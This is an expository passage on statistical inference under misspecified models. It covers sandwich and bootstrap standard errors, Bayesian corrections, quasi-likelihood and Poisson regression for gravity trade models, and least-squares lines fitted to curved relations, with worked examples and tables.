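When the model is right, the sandwich estimate of the variance is noisier than the usual one. Suppose a Poisson model with λ = 4 is right and there are 100 people. The usual estimate is the sample mean divided by n, and it is typically off by about 5%. The sandwich estimate replaces the sample mean with the sample variance and is typically off by about 15%. The extra noise lowers coverage, because an interval that is too short by some amount loses more coverage than one that is too long by the same amount gains. The loss is less than a percentage point here,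 but it becomes serious when a few cases dominate the estimate.

Davison, Koch and Koh (2019), in *Comment*, a response to Buja's group, dispute that the sandwich is worth its drawbacks when the model is only moderately wrong. The simulations with three treated cases partly support them, since the usual interval did better than HC0 whenever the variances were not far apart. The Poisson example goes against them, because 100 people are plenty for the sandwich there, and a threefold error in the variance is easy to miss if nobody checks for it.

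The formula also has trouble with heavy tails. It squares the residuals, so a single extreme value can dominate the estimated standard error, and the estimate can vary widely from sample to sample. Buja and colleagues acknowledge this and add that, for standard errors, the classical methods for limiting the influence of outliers conflict with robustness to a wrong model. They suggest, among other things, transforming variables to have bounded ranges or well-behaved tails, preferably before looking at the data.

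### Bayesian inference

A Bayesian who fits the Poisson model to the same data has the same problem. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and in a large sample the likelihood dominates. Near its peak the log-likelihood is almost a parabola with curvature nA, so the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred at the QMLE with variance −A⁻¹/n, which does not involve B. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved this for misspecified models in 2012 and concluded that Bayesian intervals are then not valid confidence intervals. The posterior concentrates around the pseudo-true value, but its width is generally wrong.

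For the doctor's visits, the posterior standard deviation is 0.20, but the estimate's actual standard deviation across samples is 0.35. This mismatch affects comparisons between data sets even if, as a Bayesian may reply, a posterior describes only belief given one data set. If two analysts each have a sample of 100 from the same population, a test based on their posterior standard deviations will find a difference between their estimates at the 5% level about 26% of the time.

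In 2013 Ulrich Müller, an econometrician at Princeton, proposed replacing the posterior with an artificial one, a normal distribution centred at the QMLE with the sandwich variance. He showed that in general this lowers the expected loss from decisions in large samples. Suppose an analyst must report an interval for λ and is penalised by its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses. An accurate 95% interval is the best choice under this rule. With 100 people, the average penalty is 2.57 using the original posterior and 1.62 using the corrected one. The correction makes no difference to a decision that depends only on the centre of the posterior, such as a point estimate judged by squared error.

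The drawback is that Müller's distribution no longer comes from a prior and a likelihood. Szpiro, Rice and Lumley (2010), in *Model-robust regression and a Bayesian "sandwich" estimator*, kept both and changed the model. They put flexible priors on the conditional mean, which may follow any curve, on the conditional variance, and on the distribution of the regressors. Each draw from the posterior then describes a whole population, and they compute the least-squares line through that population. The distribution of the resulting slopes is the posterior for the slope. They proved that, when the regressors take a limited set of values, the mean of this posterior approaches the least-squares estimate in large samples and its standard deviation approaches the sandwich standard error.

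They also ran simulations with one continuous regressor, including a case with a linear mean and unequal error variance. At n = 400, the usual interval covered 86% of the time, the sandwich interval 95% and the Bayesian interval 96%. At n = 800, the usual interval still covered only 86% of the time. Li and Rice (2022), in *A Bayesian 'sandwich' for variance estimation*, extended the idea to essentially any regression with independent outcomes. They treat the choice of a standard error as a decision problem, with a loss function that combines ordinary inference from the model with a measure of how well the model fits the data.

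In a comment on the 2019 papers by Buja's group, Roderick Little, a Bayesian statistician at the University of Michigan, recommended the construction by Szpiro and colleagues. He found it simple and even enjoyable, and thought the group's own analysis too mathematical to explain to practitioners. Buja and colleagues replied that the construction was "heroic". In their view, the analyst must explain priors that drop out in large samples, and estimate whole curves for the mean and the variance to learn a few slopes. They also argued that conditioning on the observed data hides the fact that the data could have been different. The two sides agreed on the target, which Little described as the slope that least squares would give if fitted to the whole population.

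With many regressors, Buja's group has the stronger argument, because estimating a mean and a variance that depend on ten variables at once is much harder than computing a sandwich estimate. The simulations by Szpiro and colleagues cover only one regressor. With few cases, the Bayesian construction has an advantage that neither side mentioned. Its theorem needs at least four observations at each value of the regressor. With three treated cases, the posterior for the treated mean is a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose variance is infinite, so the analyst has no standard deviation to report and can see that something is wrong. The sandwich formula gives an ordinary-looking standard error for the same data. In simulations by Imbens and Kolesár, HC0 intervals, which use this formula, covered the true value between 67% and 91% of the time, depending on how the errors were distributed.

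## Wrong distributions that still recover the right average

A correct standard error is of little use if the estimate converges to the wrong quantity. The Poisson model's pseudo-true value was 4, the true mean, although the counts were not Poisson. The Laplace model fitted to waiting times converged to the median. The form of the likelihood explains the difference, and an analyst can use it to predict which working models will recover an average.

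### The linear exponential family

Suppose an analyst has the right formula for the conditional mean, m(x; θ), with true parameter value θ₀, and may be wrong about everything else. The working distribution belongs to the *linear exponential family* if its log probability has the form

log f(y; m) = a(m) + b(y) + y c(m),

where m is the mean of the distribution. The response y and the mean m meet only in the last term, and there y appears as itself, not squared or logged. The Poisson log probability, y log m − m − log y!, fits this form with a(m) = −m and c(m) = log m. The normal distribution with a fixed variance, the Bernoulli distribution for yes-or-no responses and the gamma distribution with a fixed shape belong too.

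Wooldridge (1987), in *Specification Testing and Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, shows what follows for the score. As in the derivation of the information matrix equality, the slope of log f averages zero under the model's own distribution, so a′(m) + m c′(m) = 0. Replacing a′(m) with −m c′(m), the score for θ becomes

s(y; θ) = (y − m) × c′(m) × m′(θ),

which is the residual times something that depends only on the regressors. At θ₀ the residuals average zero among cases with the same regressor values, whatever their distribution, and so does the score.

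θ₀ maximizes the expected log likelihood, although an average score of zero could also mark a minimum. If the true mean at some x is m₀, the expected log probability there has slope (m₀ − m)c′(m) with respect to the model's mean m. Since c′(m) is 1 divided by the variance that the working distribution assumes, it is positive, so the curve rises until m reaches m₀ and falls afterwards. θ₀ gives the true mean at every x, so it maximizes the expected log probability at each one. If no other θ gives the same means, θ₀ is the pseudo-true value, and the QMLE converges to it under White's conditions.

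The members of the family differ in how they weight the residuals.

| Working distribution | Variance it assumes | c′(m), up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | constant | 1 |
| Poisson | m | 1/m |
| Gamma | proportional to m² | 1/m² |
| Bernoulli | m(1 − m) | 1/(m(1 − m)) |

A wrong variance assumption makes the estimates less precise but does not move their target. The analyst still needs sandwich standard errors.

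Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, proved a necessary and sufficient condition: only this family recovers the mean's parameters whatever the true distribution. A small example shows why no other will do. Let Y take just two values, one a distance d₁ below the mean m and the other a distance d₂ above it. For the mean to be m, their probabilities must be in the ratio d₂ to d₁. The score then averages zero only if

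d₂ × s(lower value) + d₁ × s(upper value) = 0,

so the score divided by the residual is the same at both values. This must hold for every such pair, so the ratio cannot depend on y at all. The score must be the residual times a function of m, and integrating it over m gives back the formula for the family. The Laplace score fails this test because it is +1 for every observation above m and −1 for every one below, however far away.

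### Quasi-likelihood

Wedderburn (1974), in *Quasi-likelihood functions, generalized linear models, and the Gauss-Newton method*, had reached the same equations without assuming a full distribution, which a likelihood requires. The analyst states only how the variance depends on the mean, through some function V(m). Wedderburn defined the *quasi-likelihood* as a function whose slope in m is (y − m)/V(m). For a one-parameter exponential family, it is the same as the log-likelihood. Wedderburn concluded that assuming such a family is the weakest distributional assumption possible.

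Wedderburn's quasi-likelihood is easy to confuse with White's quasi-maximum likelihood because the names are similar. White starts from a complete probability model that may be false, whereas Wedderburn's function does not have to come from any probability model.

For the doctor's visits, an analyst could assume that the variance is some constant times the mean. The constant cancels out of the equation for the estimate, which remains the sample mean. In our example the constant is 3, so the analyst multiplies the usual standard error of 0.20 by √3 and gets 0.35, the same as the sandwich standard error. In a regression, this shortcut works only if the variance is proportional to the mean.

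*Quasi-Likelihood Functions* (McCullagh, 1983) derived the large-sample theory from assumptions about the mean and variance alone. If V(m) is right, the quasi-likelihood estimator is at least as precise in large samples as any other estimator that sets a weighted sum of the residuals to zero. This extends the Gauss–Markov theorem, under which least squares is the best linear unbiased estimator when the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

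### Taking logs can change the answer

Researchers who expect effects to multiply often take the logarithm of the response and fit a line by least squares. Suppose x is 0 or 1 and the mean response is exp(0.5x), which is 1 at x = 0 and 1.65 at x = 1. Suppose also that the log responses are normal, with variance 0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1.

When the log of a variable is normal, the variable's mean is the exponential of the mean log plus half the variance of the log. At x = 0 every response is 1, so every log is 0. At x = 1 the log of the mean response is 0.5 and half the variance of the log is 0.25, so the mean log is 0.25. Least squares on the logs therefore tends to a slope of 0.25, which the analyst would read as a 28% increase in the mean response, although the true increase is 65%.

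Poisson regression with mean exp(β₀ + β₁x) makes the residuals add up to zero in each group. The fitted means approach 1 and 1.65, and the slope approaches 0.5. The responses are not counts, but only the y! in the Poisson formula requires whole numbers, and it does not involve the parameters. In a second 1984 paper, Monfort and colleagues applied the theory to Poisson models with an extra disturbance and obtained consistent estimates without specifying the disturbance's distribution.

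The slope of 0.25 describes the median response, which rises by 28%. The median and the mean can even move in opposite directions. If the variance of the logs at x = 1 were 1.2, the mean log there would be −0.1, and the median would fall by about 10% while the mean still rose by 65%. Someone budgeting for a total needs the mean. If the logs had the same variance in both groups, both methods would give 0.5.

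### The log of gravity

*The Log of Gravity* (Santos Silva and Tenreyro, 2006) brought this problem to the attention of trade economists. It examines the gravity equation, which makes expected trade between two countries proportional to powers of their GDPs and of the distance between them. Economists usually estimated these powers by taking logs and applying least squares, which recovers them only if the spread of the multiplicative error is unrelated to GDP and distance. This method also leaves out every pair of countries that does not trade, because zero has no logarithm.

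They first simulated 10,000 data sets, each with 1,000 cases, two regressors with true slopes of 1, and positive responses with one of four variance patterns. The table gives the average error in the first slope.

| Variance of the response | Least squares on logs | Normal, exponential mean | Poisson | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Equal to the mean | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
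| Equal to the mean squared | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mean plus a varying multiple of the mean squared | 0.13 | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Least squares on logs is right only in the third row, where the errors in the logs have a constant variance. There, it is also about three times as precise as Poisson regression.

The theorem covers the estimator in the normal column, but a consistent estimator can still be inaccurate in a finite sample. In the last two rows, its standard errors were 3.1 and 7.5, for a true slope of 1. With an exponential mean, normal quasi-likelihood puts the most weight on cases with large means, which are also the noisiest, and 1,000 cases were too few to average out the noise. The gamma model relies more on cases with small means. When Santos Silva and Tenreyro rounded the responses to whole numbers, as official statistics do, the gamma model's error rose to between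 0.11 and 0.17, while the Poisson error was about 0.02.

They then used exports between 136 countries in 1990, which gives 18,360 ordered pairs. Only 9,613 of these had any trade. Least squares on logs gave a distance elasticity of −1.17, and Poisson regression gave −0.78. These imply that doubling the distance cuts trade by 56% and 42%, respectively. The estimated effect of a trade agreement fell from 63% with least squares to below 20% with Poisson regression. Dropping the pairs with no trade barely changed the Poisson estimates, so the gap had to come from unequal variances or some other difference between the two methods.

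*The Log of Gravity at 15* (2022) explains that the zeros had mattered so little because most country pairs that do not trade have predicted trade close to zero, so their residuals are tiny. It also reports that the referees "were unconvinced by the practical importance of the issue".

These results depend on having the right formula for the mean, which an analyst can test. Santos Silva and Tenreyro used the RESET test, which adds the square of the fitted log mean as a regressor and checks whether it improves the fit. The test decisively rejected the log regression but did not reject the Poisson regression (p = 0.33). Wooldridge's 1987 paper gives a general method for such tests that requires two additional least-squares regressions and stays valid when the distribution is wrong.

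### Later replies

The theorem does not require the data to match a Poisson distribution's share of zeros or its variance, so some critics misunderstood it when they argued that trade data have too many zeros or too much variance for Poisson regression. Santos Silva and Tenreyro add that with the usual alternative, negative binomial regression, switching from dollars to thousands of dollars changes the elasticities, whereas in Poisson regression it changes only the constant.

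Keith Head and Thierry Mayer raised another objection in an influential review, which included a simulation where Poisson estimates were noticeably biased. Shepherd (2025), in *Bias in Poisson Pseudo-Maximum Likelihood estimation of structural gravity models*, traced the bias to unrealistically high noise in the simulated data.

Umana-Dajud (2025), in *The Variance of Gravity*, finds that Poisson estimates can be very imprecise when a policy applies to few pairs of countries, as many trade policies do. In simulations with 1,000 cases, of which three or four on average had the policy, and a true coefficient of 0.1, the Poisson estimates had a variance of 0.37 when the variance of the response equalled its mean. That is a standard deviation of about 0.6, six times the true coefficient. Least squares on logs was biased, with a mean estimate of 0.16, but its variance was only 0.06, so its typical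 error was smaller. Umana-Dajud still considers Poisson regression the best estimator when the policy applies to more than about 500 cases.

Tyazhelnikov, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *PPML, Gravity, and Heterogeneous Trade Elasticities*, dispute the original explanation of the gap between the two methods. (PPML, for Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, is trade economists' name for this use of Poisson regression.) They attribute most of the gap to elasticities that differ between flows, and reject a common elasticity in at least 57% of industries. Suppose one exporter sells 90 units with an elasticity of −0.5 and another sells 10 units with an elasticity of −1.5. A 1% rise in trade costs reduces total sales by 0.6%, although the average elasticity is −1. Poisson regression estimates a sales-weighted elasticity, like the −0.6 here, while least squares on logs estimates an unweighted average, like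 the −1. If they are right, the formula for the mean was wrong because it allowed only one elasticity.

Heavy tails cause problems even when the model for the mean is right. Egger, Ji and Wang (2026), in *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows*, studied migration, foreign investment and trade between 79 countries. In the upper tail, the share of flows larger than y falls roughly like y^(−α). The variance is finite only if α exceeds 2, and every estimate of α was below 2. The Poisson estimates still converge if α is above 1, but more slowly. With α = 1.5, halving the typical error takes eight times as much data instead of four. The sandwich formula also fails, because it estimates a variance that is infinite.

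Egger and his coauthors replace the sandwich intervals with intervals from a bootstrap that repeatedly draws samples smaller than the original. The bootstrap intervals were about 2.3 to 2.7 times as wide, and several standard findings lost their statistical significance. For foreign investment, some estimates of α were below 1. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that the flows have no finite mean, so the theorem would not apply.

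### Volatility models

Financial returns have calm and turbulent periods, so analysts model the variance of each day's return, given the past, as well as its mean. In a common model, known as GARCH, the variance hₜ for day t depends on the previous day's squared return and variance:

hₜ = ω + αr²ₜ₋₁ + βhₜ₋₁.

Here r is the return, its mean is zero for simplicity, and ω, α and β are the parameters. Analysts often estimate them with a normal likelihood, although returns have far more extreme values than a normal distribution allows. The slope of the normal log density in h is

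(r² − h)/(2h²),

which is again a residual, the squared return minus its predicted value, times a function of the past. It averages zero at the true h whatever the shape of the distribution. Bollerslev and Wooldridge (1992), in *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation and inference in dynamic models with time-varying covariances*, showed that the normal QMLE is generally consistent if the model has the conditional mean and variance right, and gave standard errors that allow for the wrong shape. Those matter here. In the simplest case of a constant variance, if returns follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the true standard error of the estimated variance is twice the usual one.

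It is tempting to use a t likelihood, since it looks more like the data. If the returns really follow that t distribution, the estimates are more precise. If they do not, the guarantee is gone. Under a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and variance h, the slope is

[6r²/(3h + r²) − 1]/(2h).

Because r² appears in the denominator, the average of r² no longer determines where the expected slope is zero. If the returns are actually normal, the expected slope is zero at an h about 22% above the true variance. A t distribution has more probability near its centre than a normal one with the same variance, so its variance must be larger to match the middle of normal data.

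The error in this example is 22% every day, so the ratio of a turbulent day's variance to a calm day's is still right. Gouriéroux, Monfort and Zakoïan (2019) build on this kind of structure in *Consistent Pseudo-Maximum Likelihood Estimators and Groups of Transformations*, adding parameters that absorb the error so that suitable functions of the original parameters are still estimated correctly. Here a free scale for the daily shocks would absorb the error, and the analyst could then recover the level of the variance from the average squared shock. For analysts who prefer to rely only on the mean and variance, *Improved estimation of dynamic models of conditional means and variances* (2024) reports simulations in which another estimator is usefully more precise than the normal QMLE.

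### Probit and tobit

A yes-or-no response must have a Bernoulli distribution, but a probit model for it can still be wrong because the model's formula for the mean comes from an assumption about an unobserved score. The assumption is that this score equals β₀ + β₁x plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and that the response is yes whenever the score is positive.

Suppose the hidden score averages 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, so the true β₁ is 1. If the standard deviation of the error is 1 at x = 0 but 2 at x = 1, the chance of a yes is 84% in both groups. Probit then estimates β₁ as zero, and more data does not fix this. The fitted probabilities are still right, so the error matters only to an analyst who wants to know how x affects the hidden score. If x takes many values, the fitted probabilities will generally be wrong too, because the formula for the mean is then wrong.

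The tobit model, which economists use for responses with many zeros, is more fragile. It treats each zero as a hidden normal variable that fell below zero, and assumes that this variable has the same variance for everyone. Suppose the hidden variable averages 0 in two equally large groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Half of each group records a zero, and the true difference in averages is 0, but in large samples tobit estimates a difference of about 0.49. It accounts for the larger positive values in the second group by raising that group's estimated average.

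In the simulations for *The Log of Gravity*, a version of tobit for trade data underestimated the first slope by 30% to 48%. The simulated data did not quite match the model's assumptions, so the test was somewhat unfair. *Estimating the Gravity Model When Zero Trade Flows are Frequent* simulated data that did follow a tobit model, but the estimates were good only when the analysis accounted for the unequal variances.

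### The share of people who never see a doctor

The Poisson model with λ = 4 gives each person a chance of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of making no visits. If the counts are negative binomial, their variance is m + m²/k, where k is a second parameter. A mean of 4 and a variance of 12 require k = 2, and the chance of a zero is

(k/(k + m))ᵏ = (2/6)² = 11.1%.

A model can match both the mean and the variance and still get the share of people who make no visits wrong. Suppose instead that a third of people never go to the doctor and the rest follow a Poisson distribution with mean 6. The mean is again 4 and the variance again 12, but now 33.5% of people make no visits. To estimate that share from a fitted model, the analyst needs a distribution that gives the right probability of zero visits. Santos Silva and Tenreyro likewise say that Poisson regression is for estimating the mean, and that estimating the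 probability of a particular count requires a correctly specified distribution.

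## Fitting a straight line to a curved relation

The guarantee for Poisson regression and related models holds only if the formula for the conditional mean is correct. A straight line is the wrong formula when Y = X². *Models as Approximations I* works out what a least squares fit estimates in this case and how uncertain that estimate is.

### The least-squares line of a population

Suppose we could observe the whole population. The population least-squares line is the line b₀ + b₁X with the smallest average squared distance to Y, E[(Y − b₀ − b₁X)²]. A little calculus gives its slope and intercept:

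β₁ = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), β₀ = E[Y] − β₁E[X],

where Cov(X, Y), the covariance, is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means. These formulas require only that X varies and that both variables have finite variances. They work for a curved mean, unequal variances and errors of any shape. The slope is therefore a *regression functional*, a quantity defined for any joint distribution of response and regressors without assuming a model. If the conditional means do lie on a line, β₁ is the slope of that line, so the definition agrees with the traditional one where the traditional one applies.

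The same line is also the closest to the conditional mean, because the scatter of Y around its conditional mean adds the same amount to the average squared distance between Y and the line, whichever line we choose.

In our example, X is uniform on 0 to 1, so E[X] = 1/2 and E[Y] = E[X²] = 1/3. The covariance of X and Y and the variance of X are both 1/12, so the slope is 1. The intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the line is X − 1/6. It runs between the two lines considered at the start, the one through the curve's endpoints and the one that touches the curve in the middle. It crosses the curve at about X = 0.21 and X = 0.79. It is too low by 1/6 at each end and too high by 1/12 in the middle.

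### Line, nonlinearity and noise

Write μ(X) for the conditional mean. Adding and subtracting terms splits any response into three parts:

Y = (β₀ + β₁X) + [μ(X) − β₀ − β₁X] + [Y − μ(X)].

The first part is the line, and the article calls the second the *nonlinearity*, η(X), and the third the *noise*, ε. Suppose Y were X² plus random scatter, and one case had X = 0.5 and Y = 0.30. The line gives 0.333 and the curve gives 0.25, so the nonlinearity is −0.083 and the noise is 0.05.

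This split is arithmetic and requires no assumptions. By definition, the noise averages zero at every value of X, while the nonlinearity averages zero only over the whole population, where it is also uncorrelated with X. In this example, the nonlinearity is X² − X + 1/6, which is positive near both ends of the range of X and negative in between.

An analyst who assumes the relation is linear treats the sum of η and ε as a random error with the same distribution at every X. But the nonlinearity η depends only on X, so drawing new responses for the same cases would change only the noise ε.

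### The slope depends on where the regressors fall

Now let X be uniform on an interval from a to b, with midpoint m, and let U = X − m be the distance from the midpoint. Then

X² = m² + 2mU + U².

U is symmetric around zero, so it is uncorrelated with U². Only the middle term contributes to the slope, which is 2m, or a + b. The slope is 1 when X ranges from 0 to 1, 2 when it ranges from 0 to 2, and 0 when it ranges from −1 to 1, although the relation between X and Y is the same in all three cases.

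The line also changes if X is distributed differently over the same interval. The slope is 0.8 if the density of X falls steadily from its highest value at 0 to zero at 1, and 1.2 if the density rises steadily from zero at 0.

*Models as Approximations I* proves that the slope can depend on the regressor distribution in this way if and only if the conditional mean is nonlinear.

Two studies can therefore estimate different slopes even when they use the same variables and the same model and the underlying relation is the same. This is one possible reason that researchers who combine studies often find more disagreement between them than chance would explain. With one regressor, a histogram of its values in each study would reveal the problem, but with several regressors, a histogram of each may not.

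Suppose the response is 1 for people who have both of two medical conditions and 0 for everyone else, and a fifth of people have each condition. In a least-squares regression on both conditions, the slope for each is 0.20 in a population where 4% of people have both, and 0.36 in one where 10% do. The slopes differ only because the conditions overlap more in the second population. The response depends on the conditions in the same way in both populations.

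The line's error also depends on the range of the data. For X² on an interval of width w, the line misses the curve by w²/6 at each end, which is 0.0017 when w is 0.1 and 0.67 when w is 2. Over a narrow enough range, almost any smooth relation is so close to straight that no realistic sample will reveal the curvature.

### Why textbooks treat regressors as fixed

Textbook regression theory treats the regressor values as fixed numbers, even when the researcher sampled people at random, so that their years of schooling are as random as their pay. The justification is a principle called *ancillarity*. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a pollster interviews 100 people or 1,000. The toss contains no information about public opinion, so the pollster should calculate the margin of error from the number of people actually interviewed.

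Regressors seem to be in the same position as the toss. If the working model gives the density of the response as f(y | x; θ) and the regressors have some unknown density g(x), the joint density is f(y | x; θ)g(x). The likelihood ratio between two parameter values is

f(y | x; θ₁)g(x) / f(y | x; θ₂)g(x),

and g(x) cancels. Which regressor values turned up says nothing about θ, so the analyst can take them as given.

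The argument requires that some value of θ gives the true conditional distribution of the response. If none does, we are left estimating the population least-squares slope, which changes with g, as we have just seen. *Models as Approximations I* states that "it is the regressor distribution that affects the parameters".

An interval that covers its target 95% of the time for every possible set of regressor values also covers it 95% of the time overall, provided the target is the same for every set. This argument for treating the regressors as fixed fails when the mean is curved, because the average of the least-squares slope then depends on the x values. An interval built to cover that average is not guaranteed to cover the population slope 95% of the time. Berk and colleagues call it "perilous" to ignore the randomness of the regressors when the model is misspecified.

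### Sampling error without noise

In the example where Y is exactly X², the line through a sample of two cases has slope x₁ + x₂. X values of 0.1 and 0.6 give a slope of 0.7, while 0.5 and 0.9 give 1.4. The estimates differ even though X determines Y exactly. Larger samples give slopes closer to 1, but the slopes still vary from sample to sample.

Algebra shows where the variation comes from. Substituting the three-part split of Y into the formula for the least-squares slope gives

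β̂₁ − β₁ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)εᵢ/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + Σ(xᵢ − x̄)ηᵢ/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

The noise term is the ordinary sampling error of regression theory. The nonlinearity term is zero if the mean is linear. If the mean is curved, η is uncorrelated with X in the population but slightly correlated with it by chance in any one sample. That correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of cases. The noise term shrinks at the same rate, so collecting more data does not make the nonlinearity term negligible by comparison.

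Statisticians sometimes call η "model bias". It biases the predictions, so at X = 0 the line is too low by 1/6, whatever the sample size. But it causes little or no bias in the estimated slope, whose target is the slope of the best line. In our example the estimates average exactly 1, because X is symmetric. In general they have a small bias proportional to 1/N, which soon becomes negligible as N grows because the standard error shrinks only as 1/√N.

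Since the noise averages zero at every value of X, the two terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. Write D for X − E[X] and σ²(X) for the variance of the noise at X. In large samples,

N × Var(β̂₁) ≈ E[D²σ²(X)]/E[D²]² + E[D²η(X)²]/E[D²]².

For the noise-free curve only the last term remains. There η = D² − 1/12, and the averages of D², D⁴ and D⁶ are 1/12, 1/80 and 1/448. So

E[D²η²] = 1/448 − 1/480 + 1/1728 = 11/15120,

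and dividing by (1/12)² gives 11/105, or about 0.105. With 100 cases the standard error of the slope is 0.032.

### The error in the usual formula

The model-trusting formula estimates the slope's variance by dividing the estimated error variance by Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². In our example the error is all nonlinearity, and its average square is 1/180, so N times the estimate approaches (1/180)/(1/12) = 1/15. The correct limit, 11/105, is 11/7 times as large, so the usual standard error is about 20% too small. A nominal 95% interval covers the population slope about 88% of the time.

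*Models as Approximations I* calls the ratio of the correct variance to the usual one the *RAV*, for ratio of asymptotic variances. With δ = η + ε, it is

RAV = E[D²δ²]/(E[D²]E[δ²]).

If the size of δ is unrelated to the distance from the mean of X, the numerator factors and the ratio is 1. The ratio is above 1 when the large deviations lie at the extremes of X and below 1 when they lie near the centre. It therefore also depends on the distribution of X, and the table shows it for the same noise-free curve, Y = X², under three distributions.

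| Distribution of X | RAV | Usual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, ½ and 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 41% too large |
| Uniform on an interval | 11/7 | 20% too small |
| Normal | 5 | 55% too small |

When the regressor takes only three values, the line is twice as far from the curve in the middle as at the ends. When the regressor is normally distributed, a few cases lie far out, where the curve is far from the line, and these cases influence the slope most. Curved relations usually depart from a line most at the extremes, so the article expects the usual standard error to be too small more often than too large.

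Adding noise makes the usual standard error more accurate. In the uniform example, the nonlinearity has a standard deviation of 0.075. If we add noise with a constant standard deviation of 0.1, the usual standard error is 9% too small, and with noise of 0.25 it is only 2% too small. So for a bounded regressor, curvature that is small relative to the noise has little effect on the accuracy of the usual standard error, though it may still affect what the slope means.

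### The sandwich and the pairs bootstrap

The robust formula for a slope already includes the extra variance. Each residual estimates δ, which combines nonlinearity and noise, so the weighted sum of squared residuals includes both. White (1980) proved in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* that the formula stays valid in large samples when the mean is nonlinear. Buja and coauthors regret the usual label, "heteroskedasticity-consistent", because it hides that the estimator is also "nonlinearity-consistent" when the regressors are random.

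The *pairs bootstrap* gives nearly the same standard error by simulation. The analyst draws N cases at random from the data, with replacement, keeping each x with its own y, and fits a line to them. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst uses the standard deviation of the slopes as the standard error. Because each new sample has different x values, the slopes vary with the regressors as well as with the noise.

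The better-known residual bootstrap keeps the x values and the fitted line, and creates new responses by adding randomly drawn residuals to the line. This treats the curvature as noise that could have occurred at any x value. In our example it would reproduce the usual standard error, which is 20% too small.

The sandwich is the exact limit of the pairs bootstrap as the resamples grow. The pairs bootstrap treats the N observed cases as a complete population, each equally likely, and draws samples of M cases from it. The large-sample theory applies to this population as to any other, so as M grows, M times the variance of the slope approaches the sandwich, which is E[D²δ²]/E[D²]² with every expectation replaced by an average over the data. The ordinary pairs bootstrap uses M = N, and its result is usually close to this limit.

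Freedman (1981) proved in *Bootstrapping Regression Models* that the bootstrap is valid both for fixed regressors and for randomly drawn pairs of regressors and response. According to *Models as Approximations I*, he was surprised that the result for random pairs did not require a linear mean. Twenty-five years later he became a leading critic of robust standard errors.

Resampling whole cases can fail when few of them are informative. With three treated cases among 30, about 4% of the resamples contain no treated case, so the slope is undefined. Kuchibhotla, Brown and Buja (2018), in *Model-free Study of Ordinary Least Squares Linear Regression*, avoid this by resampling each case's contribution to the estimating equations instead of the case itself, so the regressor part of the calculation never changes. But their method relies on the sandwich variance estimate and would have the sandwich's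 problems with small groups.

### Homeless people in Los Angeles

*Models as Approximations I* compares the three standard errors on data from 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. The response is the number of homeless people in a tract, and the regressors are median income in thousands of dollars and five percentages. The bootstrap used 100,000 resamples, and the sandwich is the HC2 version. A t-value is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and analysts conventionally look for one above about 2 or below about −2.

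| Regressor | Coefficient | Usual SE | Bootstrap SE | Sandwich SE | t, usual | t, sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | −0.183 | 0.187 | 0.114 | 0.108 | −0.98 | −1.70 |
| Vacant | 4.629 | 0.901 | 1.385 | 1.363 | 5.14 | 3.40 |
| Minority | 0.123 | 0.176 | 0.165 | 0.164 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Residential | −0.050 | 0.171 | 0.112 | 0.111 | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Commercial | 0.737 | 0.273 | 0.390 | 0.397 | 2.70 | 1.86 |
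| Industrial | 0.905 | 0.321 | 0.577 | 0.592 | 2.82 | 1.53 |

The bootstrap and sandwich standard errors agree to within 6% for every regressor. The usual standard error is far too small for some regressors and far too large for others, so no single correction to the error variance could fix it. An analyst using the usual standard errors would report that industrial and commercial land use both predict homelessness, but with bootstrap or sandwich standard errors, neither t-value reaches 2. Vacancy remains clearly significant, and income becomes borderline in a one-sided test for a negative effect.

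The table does not show how much of the gap comes from curvature and how much from unequal variances, since the sandwich estimator corrects for both without separating them. Extreme responses also contribute to the gap. When the group fitted the line by a robust method that limits their influence, the gap for the industrial share disappeared, but the gap for vacancy stayed at nearly 50%.

Long-tailed regressors seem to be the main cause. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the article, replaced each regressor value with roughly the share of tracts at or below it, which spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1. The usual and sandwich standard errors for the industrial share were then 0.238 and 0.244, and its t-value was about 0.75 with either. This fits the table of distributions above, where a bounded regressor did much less damage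 than a normal one. After this change, the slope refers to a tract's rank rather than to percentage points.

The same change worked less well on a standard data set of Boston house prices. There the sandwich standard error for the coefficient on the average number of rooms was 2.06 times the usual one before the change and 1.32 times after it.

Neither analysis was meant as careful modelling, and the group says so about the Los Angeles data. All three standard errors also assume that the tracts are independent. Neighbouring tracts probably resemble one another, and if they do, even the sandwich standard errors are likely to be too small.

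### A target that keeps the regressors fixed

Buja's group concludes that analysts should treat random regressors as random, and *Models as Approximations II* extends this from least squares to other kinds of regression. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng (2014), in *Inference for Misspecified Models With Fixed Regressors*, instead define the best line as the one closest to the conditional mean over the x values in the sample, rather than over the population's distribution of X.

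The same least-squares line estimates both targets, but its uncertainty differs between them. In the noise-free example, the sample gives the curve's exact height at each of its x values, so the fitted line equals the fixed-regressor target and its standard error for that target is zero. The usual formula is wrong here too, this time giving a standard error that is too large.

Adding noise makes the comparison less extreme. Suppose Y is X² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are 100 cases. In the table, the fixed-regressor interval is based only on the variance due to noise. The coverage figures are large-sample approximations for nominal 95% intervals.

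| Target | True standard error | Usual interval | Sandwich interval | Fixed-regressor interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best line over the population | 0.047 | 93% | 95% | 85% |
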